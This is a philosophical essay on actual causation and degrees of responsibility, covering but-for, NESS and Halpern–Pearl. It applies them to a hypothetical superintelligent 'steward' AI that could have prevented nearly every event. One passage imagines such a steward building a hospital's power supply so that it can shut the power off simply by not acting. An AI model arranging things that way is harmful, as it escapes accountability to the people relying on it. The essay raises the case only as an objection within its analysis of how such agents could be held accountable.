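# Actual causation and degrees of responsibility for an agent that could have prevented almost anything

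## The problem and the tests: but-for, NESS, Halpern–Pearl and degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and the particular things that brought it about. "Thirty years of heavy smoking gave David lung cancer" is a claim about actual causation, and it may be false even though smoking causes lung cancer in general. Courts have to settle such claims before they make anyone pay for a loss, and engineers have to settle them when they work out why a system failed. Philosophers have looked for a definition of actual causation at least since David Hume in the eighteenth century. Computer scientists have looked for one since about 2000, and some of them also use a number between 0 and 1 to measure how responsible a cause was for the outcome.

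Most examples in this literature concern agents with ordinary powers, who throw a rock or cast a vote. Writers on advanced AI discuss far more capable agents. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent authority with binding but bounded powers, and asks whether the people under it could ever hold it accountable. Here, a steward is an aligned agent of this kind, a very capable AI system to which a civilization has entrusted its protection or its government. "Aligned" means that it pursues aims the people it serves would endorse. No steward exists, but part of what Rost means by accountability is that an institution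 can be made to justify its decisions and can suffer consequences for poor performance. Neither makes much sense unless somebody can say which outcomes the institution caused.

Suppose the steward can speak to most people and can direct vehicles, power, money and repair crews. A cyclist falls on an icy road. The steward could have gritted the road, closed it, or telephoned him at breakfast and kept him talking until the ice had melted. Two strangers meet on a train and later marry, and the steward could have held one of them up at the ticket barrier. Such an agent is ubiquitous, meaning that for almost every event, it had an available action that would have changed whether the event happened. Usually it had a great many, because a small disturbance early on is enough to prevent a specific event later. An ordinary person could have prevented a few things nearby, whereas the steward could have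 prevented nearly everything except events like earthquakes and exploding stars.

Ubiquity is a claim about each event taken separately. It does not imply that the steward could have prevented every event at once, since sending its only free crew to one town may leave it unable to help another. The steward also might not have known which action would have worked. That it could have prevented an event is therefore a rather weak claim, but it is nearly all that the law's ordinary test of causation requires.

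### Causal models

The formal tests all require a precise statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Computer scientists write this as a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the version used here, though social scientists have worked with such equations since the 1920s.

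A story from the philosopher Ned Hall serves as the standard example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle; had she not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. One model of the story has five variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- ST: Suzy throws
- BT: Billy throws
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle
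- BH: Billy's rock hits the (intact) bottle
- BS: the bottle shatters

The equations are SH = ST (if Suzy throws, she hits), BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit), and BS = SH ∨ BH (either hit breaks the bottle). Whatever made the two of them throw is represented by exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. A context, written u, is a particular setting of these variables. In the context where both throw, the equations give SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1, which is what happened. No variable may depend on itself, directly or through other variables, so that each context has exactly one solution.

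*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) explains that the equals sign works here as it does in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the other way round. This matters for interventions. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we replace the equation for ST with ST = 0, leave every other equation alone and solve again. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [ST ← 0] BS = 1 means that in model M and context u, BS would be 1 if ST were set to 0. This is true here because Billy's throw would still shatter the bottle.

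Halpern and Pearl argue in *Causes and Explanations* that defining causes with a causal model is not circular, though it may seem so. The model's equations contain general knowledge, such as that a hard rock breaks a bottle, and the definitions use that knowledge to determine what caused a particular event. The tests are needed to work out who broke the bottle, because the equations of the rock model don't specify it.

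### The but-for test

A fact is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, everything else following its usual laws. In symbols, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if

- (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ, so that both the fact and the outcome are real, and
- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ for some other value x′.

The but-for test is the standard test in the law of civil wrongs, and it works well in most disputes. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, finds it strict, clear and objective, and says judges seldom disagree about the result.

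The but-for test fails in the bottle case. If ST is set to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still breaks. If BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still breaks it. Neither throw is therefore a but-for cause, though Suzy plainly broke the bottle. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed to rescue the idea by requiring only that a cause begin a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. This does not help here, because the shattering does not depend on Suzy's hit, even though her hit depends on her throw. If SH is set to 0, the equation for BH gives 1, so the bottle still shatters.

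The but-for test has a related difficulty with elections. Eleven people vote for Mr. B or Mr. G, and all choose Mr. B. He would still have won 10–1 if any one vote had been different, so by the but-for test nobody's vote caused his victory. If he wins 6–5, each of the six votes for him is a but-for cause, since changing any one of them would have elected Mr. G.

The same test applies to the steward, with "the steward did not intervene" as the fact in question. By the definition of ubiquity, the steward could have made the difference in each case, the cyclist's fall and the marriage. So the test that was too strict to count Suzy's throw as a cause, though she did break the bottle, rules out very little when applied to the steward.

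### The NESS test

Lawyers met the trouble with two sufficient causes long before computer scientists did. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out a remedy in *Causation in the Law* in 1959, the philosopher J. L. Mackie developed a similar idea, and in 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright gave the test its present form and its name. A cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. More fully, A is a NESS cause of B if there is a set S = {A₁, …, Aₖ} such that

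- every member of S actually occurred, and A is one of them;
- S is sufficient for B;
- S without A is not sufficient for B.

The test still requires a cause to be necessary, but only within a chosen set of facts. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are enough for a majority and any five are not. Each vote belongs to some such group of six, so each is a NESS cause of the victory. West argues that a test like this would serve Scots law better than but-for with its judge-made exceptions.

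The bottle case is harder for the NESS test. Suzy's throw passes because it is sufficient by itself for the bottle to break, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is sufficient for nothing. But Billy's throw seems to pass too, since he never misses. A defender of the test will want to add to Billy's set the condition that the bottle was still standing when his rock arrived, which was false. Wright makes the corresponding move in a case where someone shoots a woman dead before the poison she has drunk can work. Halpern objects that the shorter set was already sufficient, because if the bottle is standing when Billy's rock arrives, it breaks, and if it is not standing, it is already broken. He argues that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined and that any good definition would probably need structural equations. *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (Wright, 2011) responds to the test's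 critics, but Halpern complained in 2014 that the notion of a causal law on which Wright relies was still undefined.

Halpern also asks which events may go into the set, and in particular whether things that did not happen may. This last question is close to the main issue for a steward, though it is a side issue for most defendants, because nearly everything one might blame a steward for is something it did not do.

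### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Pearl kept the idea of dependence but also tested for it with other variables changed. The shattering did not depend on Suzy's throw as things stood, but it would have if Billy had not thrown his rock. They call such a setting of other variables a contingency. The altered situation in which the outcome does not occur, which shows that the candidate is a cause, may be called its witness world.

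The obvious danger is that the same reasoning works for Billy, by way of the contingency in which Suzy does not throw. Much of the definition exists to stop this. In its original version of 2001, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold, where X may be one variable or several:

- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2. The model's variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w for W such that
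  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values those variables actually had.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Z is roughly the set of variables on the path from the cause to the outcome, and W is the set of remaining variables. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under the contingency W = w. AC2(b) limits this test by requiring that the outcome occur under the same contingency when the candidate cause is restored, even if any of the variables on the path are returned to their actual values. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts, such as "Suzy threw and sneezed".

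To test Suzy's throw, we put BT in W and set it to 0. If she does not throw, the bottle stays intact, which satisfies AC2(a). If she throws, it breaks, and resetting SH to 1 or BH to 0 makes no difference, which satisfies AC2(b). To test Billy's throw, we put ST in W and set it to 0. AC2(a) holds again, but AC2(b) fails. BH lies on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle breaking, and its actual value was 0 because his rock never touched an intact bottle. If we reset BH to 0 with Suzy not throwing, the bottle stays intact even though Billy throws. No other way of dividing up the variables makes his throw a cause.

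Counterexamples followed. For the journal version of 2005, Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) so that it must also hold when only some of the variables in W move to their new values. Philosophers produced further counterexamples to that, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced the core of the definition with something simpler:

- AC2(aᵐ). There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

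The formula looks the same as before, but w must now be what really happened. While changing the candidate cause, we may freeze other variables only at their actual values. AC2(b) becomes unnecessary, since setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we freeze BH at 0, so that Billy's rock does not hit, and take away Suzy's throw. Neither rock then hits, and the bottle stays intact. Freezing variables in this way never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. People argue about such cases in a similar way, by pointing out that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

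The simplification has a drawback in cases like the 11–0 vote. Freezing ten votes at their actual values and changing the eleventh gives 10–1, so no single vote is a cause. Any six votes together are a cause, since changing all six would elect Mr. G and changing only five would not. There are 462 ways to choose six voters from eleven, so the victory has 462 causes. Halpern calls each vote in such a group "part of a cause" and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only a part in this sense. He proves that any part of a cause under the modified 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier versions, so the 2015 definition is the strictest of the three.

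### Degrees of responsibility

A voter in a landslide and a voter in a 6–5 result are both causes under the original definition, and that seems to leave something out. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference by counting how far the world has to change before the candidate becomes decisive. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

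1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must leave their actual values for AC2 to hold.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to change sides before a given vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election nobody else has to change, so k = 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. The five who voted for Mr. G are not causes of his rival's victory and have degree 0. In general, when an odd number of people choose between two candidates and the winner is ahead by m votes, k is (m − 1)/2 and each winning voter has degree 2/(m + 1). A 1001–0 result gives 1/501. The degree depends on the margin and not on the size of the electorate, so the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern give this example and concede that a winning voter in the larger election may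 feel that the responsibility is more diffuse.

These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total. The eleven degrees of 1/6 add up to 11/6, and the six degrees of 1 add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern also do not offer them as a measure of moral responsibility. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

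The choice of 1/(k + 1) is also fairly loose. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2ᵏ as another candidate, which would lower a voter's responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Some psychological evidence supports the original rule. Halpern cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people seemed to assign responsibility in roughly this way, and their later work with Zultan, which suggests that people also care about how many different ways a person's act could have been decisive.

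Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies one allows. In the five-variable model it is 1, even though she is not a but-for cause. Her throw is decisive when BH is held at 0, its actual value, so the contingency changes no variable from its actual value and k is 0. One might object that this contingency is unreasonable, because in it Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. If one rules it out, the nearest remaining contingency is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 in both cases.

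### What the later tests are for

| Test | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | A vote in the 11–0 win | A winning vote at 6–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no | no | no | yes |
| NESS | yes | disputed | yes | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, original | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | yes | no | part of a cause | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

Some "no" answers in the but-for row become "yes" in the rows below, but no "yes" becomes "no". Two examples can't establish this in general, but it fits the authors' shared aim of finding causes that but-for misses. Hart, Honoré and Wright wanted to hold wrongdoers responsible even when somebody else's wrong would have done the same damage. Halpern and Pearl wanted to capture effects that do not depend on their causes under the actual circumstances.

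The definitions' restrictive clause, AC2(b), does not shorten the steward's list, because it removes only the extra candidates that AC2(a) admits by allowing contingencies. Billy was never a but-for cause, so he is a candidate only under AC2(a), and AC2(b) excludes him. AC2(b) does not exclude a fact on which the outcome straightforwardly depended, and Halpern proves that every single-variable but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions. Suzy is left off a list that she belongs on, while the steward has the opposite problem of being on nearly every list. Two additions to the basic theory can remove causes or discount them: a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how typical or proper they are, and the degree of blame, which weighs responsibility by what the agent believed or ought to have believed. Both need information that the equations do not contain.

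### Four requirements

Before comparing tests, West asks what a test of causation is for and arrives at three criteria. It should limit liability, be clear enough that different judges reach the same result, and not be needlessly harsh on the injured party. A notion of responsibility suited to a steward needs its own criteria, and at least four seem necessary.

The test must distinguish between events. If it finds the steward responsible to the same degree for a murder, a late train and a happy marriage, a regulator cannot act on the finding. This is West's criterion of limiting liability applied to a new kind of defendant. West credits the but-for test with blocking many claims, but it does so largely because most defendants could not have prevented most harms. For a defendant that could have prevented almost anything, something else must limit liability. A graded answer would be enough,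 provided the grades differ from one event to the next.

The notion must be able to distinguish between the agents behind a single harm, such as the person who did it, an official whose job was to stop it, and a steward that might have stopped it and a million other things. It need not always do so. The eleven voters did the same thing in the same position, so equal degrees are right for them. But a causal model has no built-in mark for the difference between doing and allowing. "The steward did not intervene" and "the arsonist struck a match" are values of two variables, and the definitions treat them alike.

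It must give the same answer when someone describes the same facts with more or fewer variables. The tests are far from doing this, as the bottle example shows. If the model leaves out the hits, SH and BH, it has only the two throws and the equation BS = ST ∨ BT, and under the original definition Suzy and Billy are both causes with degree 1/2. When the hits are included, Billy's degree falls to 0. One can fairly reply that the short model omits a relevant fact, whose rock arrived first, so the two models do not describe the same facts.

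That reply does not cover every case. Suppose the two rocks land together, and either would have broken the bottle. Under the modified definition, in the model with only the throws and the shattering, each throw is only part of a cause. Suppose we then add three variables, for "only Suzy threw", "only Billy threw" and "both threw", and the bottle shatters if any of them is 1. The throws already determine the values of all three. But if we hold "only Billy threw" at its actual value of 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter. Her throw is now a full cause, and by the same reasoning so is Billy's. Halpern gives an example of this form in his 2015 paper and regards the result as a feature, because someone who includes those variables evidently cares how the outcome came about.

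The values a variable can take can matter as much as the number of variables. Halpern takes an example from Livengood in which one candidate beats another 17–2. If a third candidate also stands but gets no votes, the two losing voters become causes of the winner's victory under the original and updated definitions. In the witness world, eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate instead, and a losing voter joins them to produce a tie. The 1/(k + 1) rule gives that losing voter a degree of responsibility of 1/9, compared with 1/8 for each of the winner's own voters.

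Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the dispute to which model represents the world better. That defence is reasonable in a courtroom, where each side can attack the other's model. It is weaker for a steward, which would probably keep the most detailed records and could supply the model others use to judge it.

Finally, the steward must be able to apply the notion before it acts, because an agent that wants to act responsibly needs to know what it will be responsible for under each of its options. Halpern and Pearl describe their notion as retrospective, suited to asking what caused an outcome once all the relevant facts are known, and AC1 accordingly requires that the candidate cause and the outcome have both occurred. A steward could still use the test by supposing, for each option, that it had taken that option, and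 applying the test to the future it predicts.

Doing so could take a lot of computation. Under the modified definition, one has to consider which of the other variables to freeze, and with n of them there are 2ⁿ possibilities. That is eight for Suzy's throw and more than 10³⁰ for a model with a hundred other variables. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case. The original definition is even harder to check when variables can take more than two values. Worst cases may be rare in practice, and small models are quick to check, but a steward would have to run the check for every option and every event that the option might affect. The natural way to reduce the work is to leave variables out, but this can change the verdict.

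## A fire the steward could have stopped: why the refined tests do not help by themselves

An arsonist sets fire to a warehouse at night, and it burns down. The steward could have sent a crew in time or switched on the sprinklers, and it did neither. Three variables are enough to model this: H = 1 if the arsonist lights the fire (the hazard), V = 1 if the steward intervenes, and D = 1 if the warehouse burns down (the damage). The equation is

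D = H × (1 − V),

so the warehouse burns only if the arsonist lights the fire and the steward does not intervene. What actually happened is H = 1 and V = 0, which gives D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

### Running the tests

If we set V to 1 and leave H alone, D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the steward's inaction is a but-for cause of the damage. If we set H to 0 instead, D is again 0, so the arsonist's act is also a but-for cause.

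Under the NESS test, H = 1 and V = 0 are both causes of D = 1, because each is a necessary element of the sufficient set {H = 1, V = 0}. Without V = 0, the set is no longer sufficient, because the warehouse survives an arsonist if the steward intervenes. Without H = 1, it is not sufficient either, because the steward's inaction does not burn anything down by itself.

V = 0 can belong in a set of actual conditions even though it records something that did not happen. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, state Wright's test as covering an agent's "action (or inaction)", and their own illustrations rely on absences. In one, a stabbing was sufficient for a death partly because there was no hospital nearby. If absences were left out, the arsonist's act would fail the test too. Lighting a fire is sufficient for a warehouse to burn down only if nobody puts the fire out, and the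 steward always could. Without V = 0, or a positive description of the same thing such as "the crew stayed at the station", the arsonist's act does not belong to a sufficient set.

Fumerton and Kress tighten the test in another way, by adding a condition that blocks a logical trick. The trick can get an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the arsonist's shirt, past the rule that the set must be insufficient without it. The added condition does not exclude the steward's inaction, which is one of only two elements in the set and is plainly not redundant.

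The remaining test is the Halpern–Pearl definition, and Halpern proves that a single-variable but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of it. The proof is short because it needs no contingency. If X = x is a but-for cause of φ, then setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented φ.

- AC1 holds, because X = x and φ both occurred.
- For AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ), let W be the empty set. With nothing else to change or freeze, both conditions reduce to the but-for test, which X = x passes.
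- For AC2(b), we put X back to x and return any other variables we like to their actual values. Since x is the actual value of X, this changes nothing, and φ still occurs.
- The updated version requires the same for every subset of W. The empty set has no subset except itself, so there is nothing more to check.
- AC3 holds, because X is a single variable and has no smaller part that could do the work.

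In the warehouse case, X is V, x is 0 and x′ is 1. In the witness world, the arsonist lights the same fire and the steward puts it out. Since W is empty, k is 0 and the steward's degree of responsibility is 1. The arsonist's degree is also 1, by the same argument with H in place of V.

The same proof works for events other than fires. Let φ be any event, and let V now stand for whichever of the steward's choices bears on it. Because the steward is ubiquitous, some other value of V would have prevented φ in almost every case. So what the steward did or failed to do is a but-for cause of almost every event, and a Halpern–Pearl cause in all three versions, with degree of responsibility 1. It is also a NESS cause, because the steward's choice and all the other conditions in place when it chose form a sufficient set. This triviality result follows easily from Halpern's proposition.

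A more detailed model does not lower the steward's degree of responsibility. We could add variables for the wind, the smoke alarm and the position of the nearest crew. As long as the larger model still implies that an intervention would have saved the warehouse, W can stay empty and the degree stays at 1. If we split V into one variable for the sprinklers and another for the crew, either of which would have saved the building, the steward has two omissions, each with degree 1 for the same fire. The verdict therefore satisfies the requirement that it should not depend on how many variables we use, but only because almost nothing changes it.

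A cleverer definition of the same kind is also unlikely to separate the arsonist from the steward. Let N = 1 − V, so that N = 1 means that the steward holds back. The equation becomes D = H × N, with H and N both equal to 1. Swapping H and N changes neither the equation nor the actual values, so any test that uses only these must treat lighting the fire the same way as failing to put it out.

### A thousand fires and a cup of coffee

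Suppose that a thousand arsonists each light one fire on the same night, in a thousand different places, and that the steward has enough crews for all of them and sends none. For fire i,

Dᵢ = Hᵢ × (1 − Vᵢ), with Hᵢ = 1 and Vᵢ = 0.

The steward has degree of responsibility 1 for all thousand fires, while each arsonist has degree 1 for his own fire and 0 for the other 999, which would have burned whatever he did.

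One of these fires destroys a garden shed. Another kills a family of five while the steward watches through the building's cameras. The steward's degree of responsibility is 1 for both. A regulator could weight each fire by the damage it did, but the ranking of the fires would then come entirely from the weights, which the regulator could have worked out without a causal model. The steward's degrees of responsibility sum to 1,000, which is just the number of fires.

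The measure worked better for elections because k varied with the margin of victory. For the steward, k is 0 each time. Its degree of responsibility can fall below 1 only where it could not have prevented the harm alone, for instance because several agents had to act together, but the steward could have prevented almost any event alone.

Good behaviour barely improves the steward's score. Suppose the steward has one crew, which can save one building, and let C be the number of the building it chooses, from 1 to 1,000. It sends the crew to the family at number 417. Setting C to any other building's number would have saved that building, so the choice C = 417 is a but-for cause of 999 losses, with degree 1 for each. Sending the crew to the shed would also have been a cause of 999 losses. The steward could easily calculate this before acting, since it has no contingencies to search through,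 but the result would not help it decide where to send the crew.

Good events have the same structure. Beebee (2004) imagines a woman called Maite drinking coffee in Mexico City. If every omission on which an event depends is a cause of it, Beebee's failure to shoot Maite before she put the kettle on is one cause of her drinking the coffee. Let K = 1 if Maite puts the kettle on, S = 1 if someone shoots her first, and C = 1 if she gets her coffee. Then C = K × (1 − S), which has the same form as the warehouse equation. The steward could also have stopped Maite by cutting off her electricity, so it has degree 1 of responsibility for the coffee, as she does. It has the same degree of responsibility for the deaths of the family that burned.

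Philosophers call this the problem of profligate omissions. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* gives the standard example. A gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, but the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. People who build causal models seldom run into this problem because they don't include a variable for the Queen, and choosing variables this way excludes most omissions before the definition is applied. They can't exclude the steward, because a model meant to show what the steward is responsible for needs a variable for what it did. Without that variable, the steward's responsibility is 0 for everything.

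### If omissions cause nothing

Beebee's solution is to deny that omissions ever cause anything. On the view she favours, causation is a relation between events, and a failure to act is not an event, so it cannot be a cause. But if Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die, most people would say that her failure to water them killed them. They would not say this of a stranger on the other side of the world. Beebee thinks people draw this line by what is normal or what somebody ought to have done, and that facts about causation do not depend on such things. She therefore counts no omissions as causes, because she sees no principled place to stop between that and counting every omission on which the orchids' death depended.

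Mumford and Anjum share her view. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, they agree with the legal philosopher Michael Moore that omissions cannot be causes. They describe an evenly matched tug-of-war between philosophers and theologians, in which one philosopher gives up and walks away. The theologians then win, but their pulling moves the rope, and the philosopher's departure is only the occasion for their victory. The philosopher Phil Dowe takes a milder position, which Bernstein's survey lists as the view that omissions are "quasi-causal", or something like causes.

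The denial is attractive in the warehouse case because it finally lets us tell the two agents apart. The match, the fuel and the oxygen did all the causing. The arsonist's degree of responsibility stays at 1, and the steward's drops to 0.

But suppose a plague breaks out in a city. The steward has a vaccine and the means to distribute it, leaves it in storage for no good reason, and two million people die. With H for the outbreak and D for the deaths, the equation is again D = H × (1 − V), and the steward's degree of responsibility is 0, the same as for Maite's coffee. Every omission that used to score 1 now scores 0, so a regulator still can't use the scores to tell them apart.

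Denying that omissions are causes also makes a lot depend on how a mechanism happens to work. Bernstein compares two weapons, one that detonates if somebody presses a lever at a certain time and one that detonates if somebody fails to press it. Civilians die in either case, and she sees no moral or explanatory difference between the person who presses the first lever and the person who leaves the second alone. If omissions cause nothing, only the first person caused the deaths. This would matter more for a steward than for most people, because a steward might design the mechanisms. If a steward has built a hospital's power supply to shut down unless the steward renews an authorization every hour, it can cut off the power by doing nothing.

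Denying that absences are causes also raises a difficulty about ordinary killings. Bernstein notes that a bullet through the heart causes an absence of oxygen, which causes death. If absences cause nothing, that chain is broken, and we need another reason to count the shooter as a cause of the death. Wright (2014), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, claims that absences are part of every causal chain involving human action. He therefore thinks that Moore's denial that absences are causes destroys the main premise of Moore's book, that causation is the dominant basis of legal responsibility.

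Beebee distinguishes causing an event from explaining it, and borrows from David Lewis the idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" gives such information without identifying the particular shot that killed him. "The orchids died because Flora did not water them" also gives such information, namely that the history contained no watering by Flora and that events would have gone differently if it had. Beebee could likewise accept that two million people died of the plague because the steward kept the vaccine in storage, even though, on her view, its keeping the vaccine there caused nothing.

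This seems right as far as it goes, but by Beebee's own account it is also true that the orchids died because you did not water them, and that she attended a seminar because no polar bear attacked her. The problem with these explanations is that they are inadequate for the asker's purpose. If the asker wants to know whom to blame for the orchids, an adequate answer must consider who is to blame. This is the wrong order for a steward's case, because the regulator wanted a causal finding to help it decide whether to blame the steward, and now has to form a view about blame before it can choose among a huge number of true explanations.

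Mumford and Anjum instead base responsibility for omissions on power. In their example, Spider-Man lets a burglar run past him and later finds that the same man has killed his uncle. They say Spider-Man did not cause the death but is right to blame himself, because he could easily have stopped the burglar. They add that if one ought to do something, one's responsibility to do it grows with one's ability, so the strongest swimmer at a lake has the most responsibility to save a drowning man. This distinguishes the steward from a passer-by at the same fire. It does much less to distinguish the steward's thousand fires from one another, since the steward is about equally able to stop each one. The difference has to come from the condition "if one ought to", which Mumford and Anjum leave to moral and legal theory.

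This dispute also continues in law. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome. Stark thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should count omissions as causes, when it could instead make failing to prevent a result a separate ground of responsibility. The choice might matter a good deal to a court, but it settles little for a steward, because a separate ground would still need a rule about which failures count, and "could have prevented it" would cover nearly all of them.

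### If only near possibilities count

Another way to shorten the list is to keep causation by omission but require that the missing act was a realistic prospect. Philosophers express this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is closer to ours the less would have to be different. Beebee constructs the following definition on behalf of her opponents. The absence of an event of type A caused b if and only if

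- b would not have occurred if an A-type event had occurred, and
- an A-type event occurs in a world reasonably close to the actual one.

She goes on to reject it, but Bernstein defends something similar in *Omissions as Possibilities*. Bernstein does not think omissions are strictly causes, but she calls them causally salient when the missing event happens in a nearby world. If an airline technician skips a safety check and the plane crashes, very little would have to change for him to have done the check. For Barack Obama to have done it, he would have had to know that the plane needed checking, know how to check it and be at the airport. Abraham Lincoln would also have had to be alive. In Bernstein's account, the missing act is usually close because neither ignorance nor any physical obstacle stands in the agent's way.

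For people this filter works quite well. It rules out the Queen as a cause of the plant's death, and the stranger on the other side of the world as a cause of the death of Flora's neighbour's orchids. It also distinguishes between bystanders at the same death. Bernstein compares three people who see a man choking. One knows the Heimlich manoeuvre and doesn't bother, one has never learned it, and one knows it but is physically incapacitated. The rescue is a close possibility only for the first.

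The filter removes almost none of the steward's omissions. Suppose we measure distance crudely, by counting the facts about an agent that would have had to be different for it to stop a fire. The count is 1 for a passer-by who saw the flames and did not use the phone in his hand, since only his decision would have had to be different. It might be 4 for a man asleep across town, who would have had to be awake, be nearby, notice the fire and decide to report it. The steward was watching all thousand fires and had a crew free for each, so its count is 1 every time. No cut-off can exclude any of the steward's thousand omissions without also excluding the passer-by's.

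The filter might still help in one case. Beebee says that the world in which she shoots Maite is very distant. Her character makes it distant, since she could presumably get hold of a gun. An aligned steward would have no inclination to ruin Maite's morning either, so if character counts towards distance, the steward no longer gets absurd credit for the coffee.

Appealing to character, however, excuses the wrong agents. Beebee imagines a man, Z, who ignores his dog's eye infection until the dog goes blind. If Z has always been a terrible owner, a world in which he takes the dog to the vet may be no closer than one in which a stranger does, and his long negligence would then excuse him. A steward that had never cared about a district would likewise be excused for letting it burn.

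Bernstein sees this problem and replies that in an emergency we should ask what the agent was able to do in a thin slice of time, ignoring its earlier dispositions. Where there is no emergency, she blames the agent for not having corrected the disposition. Her reply deals with Z, and also with a bystander who lets a man choke because he despises the man's race. But if we ignore the steward's dispositions, it again counts as able to make every intervention, including the one that would have stopped Maite's coffee. The filter then removes almost nothing unless we count dispositions, which would clear a callous steward.

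Beebee's other objection is that nobody can say how close is "reasonably close". We may be able to judge that one world is closer than another, but any cut-off would be arbitrary, and one that works for dogs might not work for drug companies. Bernstein accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks that comparisons are often enough. For example, a hobbyist standing near the plane, who knows how to do the check but not that the technician will skip it, is closer to doing it than Obama is, and we need not decide whether the hobbyist's failure counts.

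Comparisons might be enough for a steward too, since a graded answer would do. But ranking omissions by how hard each fire would have been to stop is a poor guide to how much each omission mattered. Real stewards would have limits, so a fire next to a station would be easier to stop than one in a remote forest. These differences shrink as the steward becomes more capable.

Bernstein also concedes that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral responsibility. In one of her cases, Billy thinks of pouring salt into Suzy's drink as a mean joke but decides against it. Suzy dies because, unknown to him, she urgently needed electrolytes. His saving her was a very close possibility, but nobody would blame him. A steward is constantly in Billy's position. Holding a traffic light on red for two more seconds might have kept a cyclist away from a patch of ice, and the only obstacle was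 that the steward had no idea it would help.

Someone might reply that the long list is correct because the steward really is responsible for everything within its reach. Bernstein nearly accepts this view when she discusses Peter Singer's argument that we must give to famine relief for the same reason that we must pull a drowning child out of the water. She thinks the two rescues are equally close for people who know about the famine and can send money, and she accepts that the obligation is the same. For a steward, almost every preventable death would be like the drowning child's. But Singer's principle has a condition that closeness lacks. It requires us to prevent something bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On that principle, a steward with one crew ought to save the family and has no duty to save the shed if that means letting the family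 burn, even though the two rescues are equally close.

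## The neighbour's unwatered flowers: using norms to decide which omissions count

A homeowner goes away during hot, dry weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Before deciding whether the neighbour's failure to water them caused their death, most people would want to know whether the neighbour had agreed to do it. An agreement makes no difference to the tests discussed so far, because it doesn't change what would have happened if somebody had watered the flowers.

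Everyday speech seems to follow a definition that Beebee sets out. The absence of an act caused an event if the act would have prevented the event, and if its absence is either abnormal or breaks a moral, legal, epistemic or other norm. In one of her examples, England lose a football match after Beckham crosses the ball into the penalty area and Owen fails to reach it. People will count Owen's failure as a cause of the defeat, but not that of Seaman, the goalkeeper, because scoring from crosses is not his job, even though he would surely have scored if he had somehow got there. Beebee thinks this definition fits ordinary judgments as well as anyone could wish, but she rejects it as an account of what causation is. It is still worth applying to a steward that can do nearly everything, because it could rule out most of the steward's omissions as causes.

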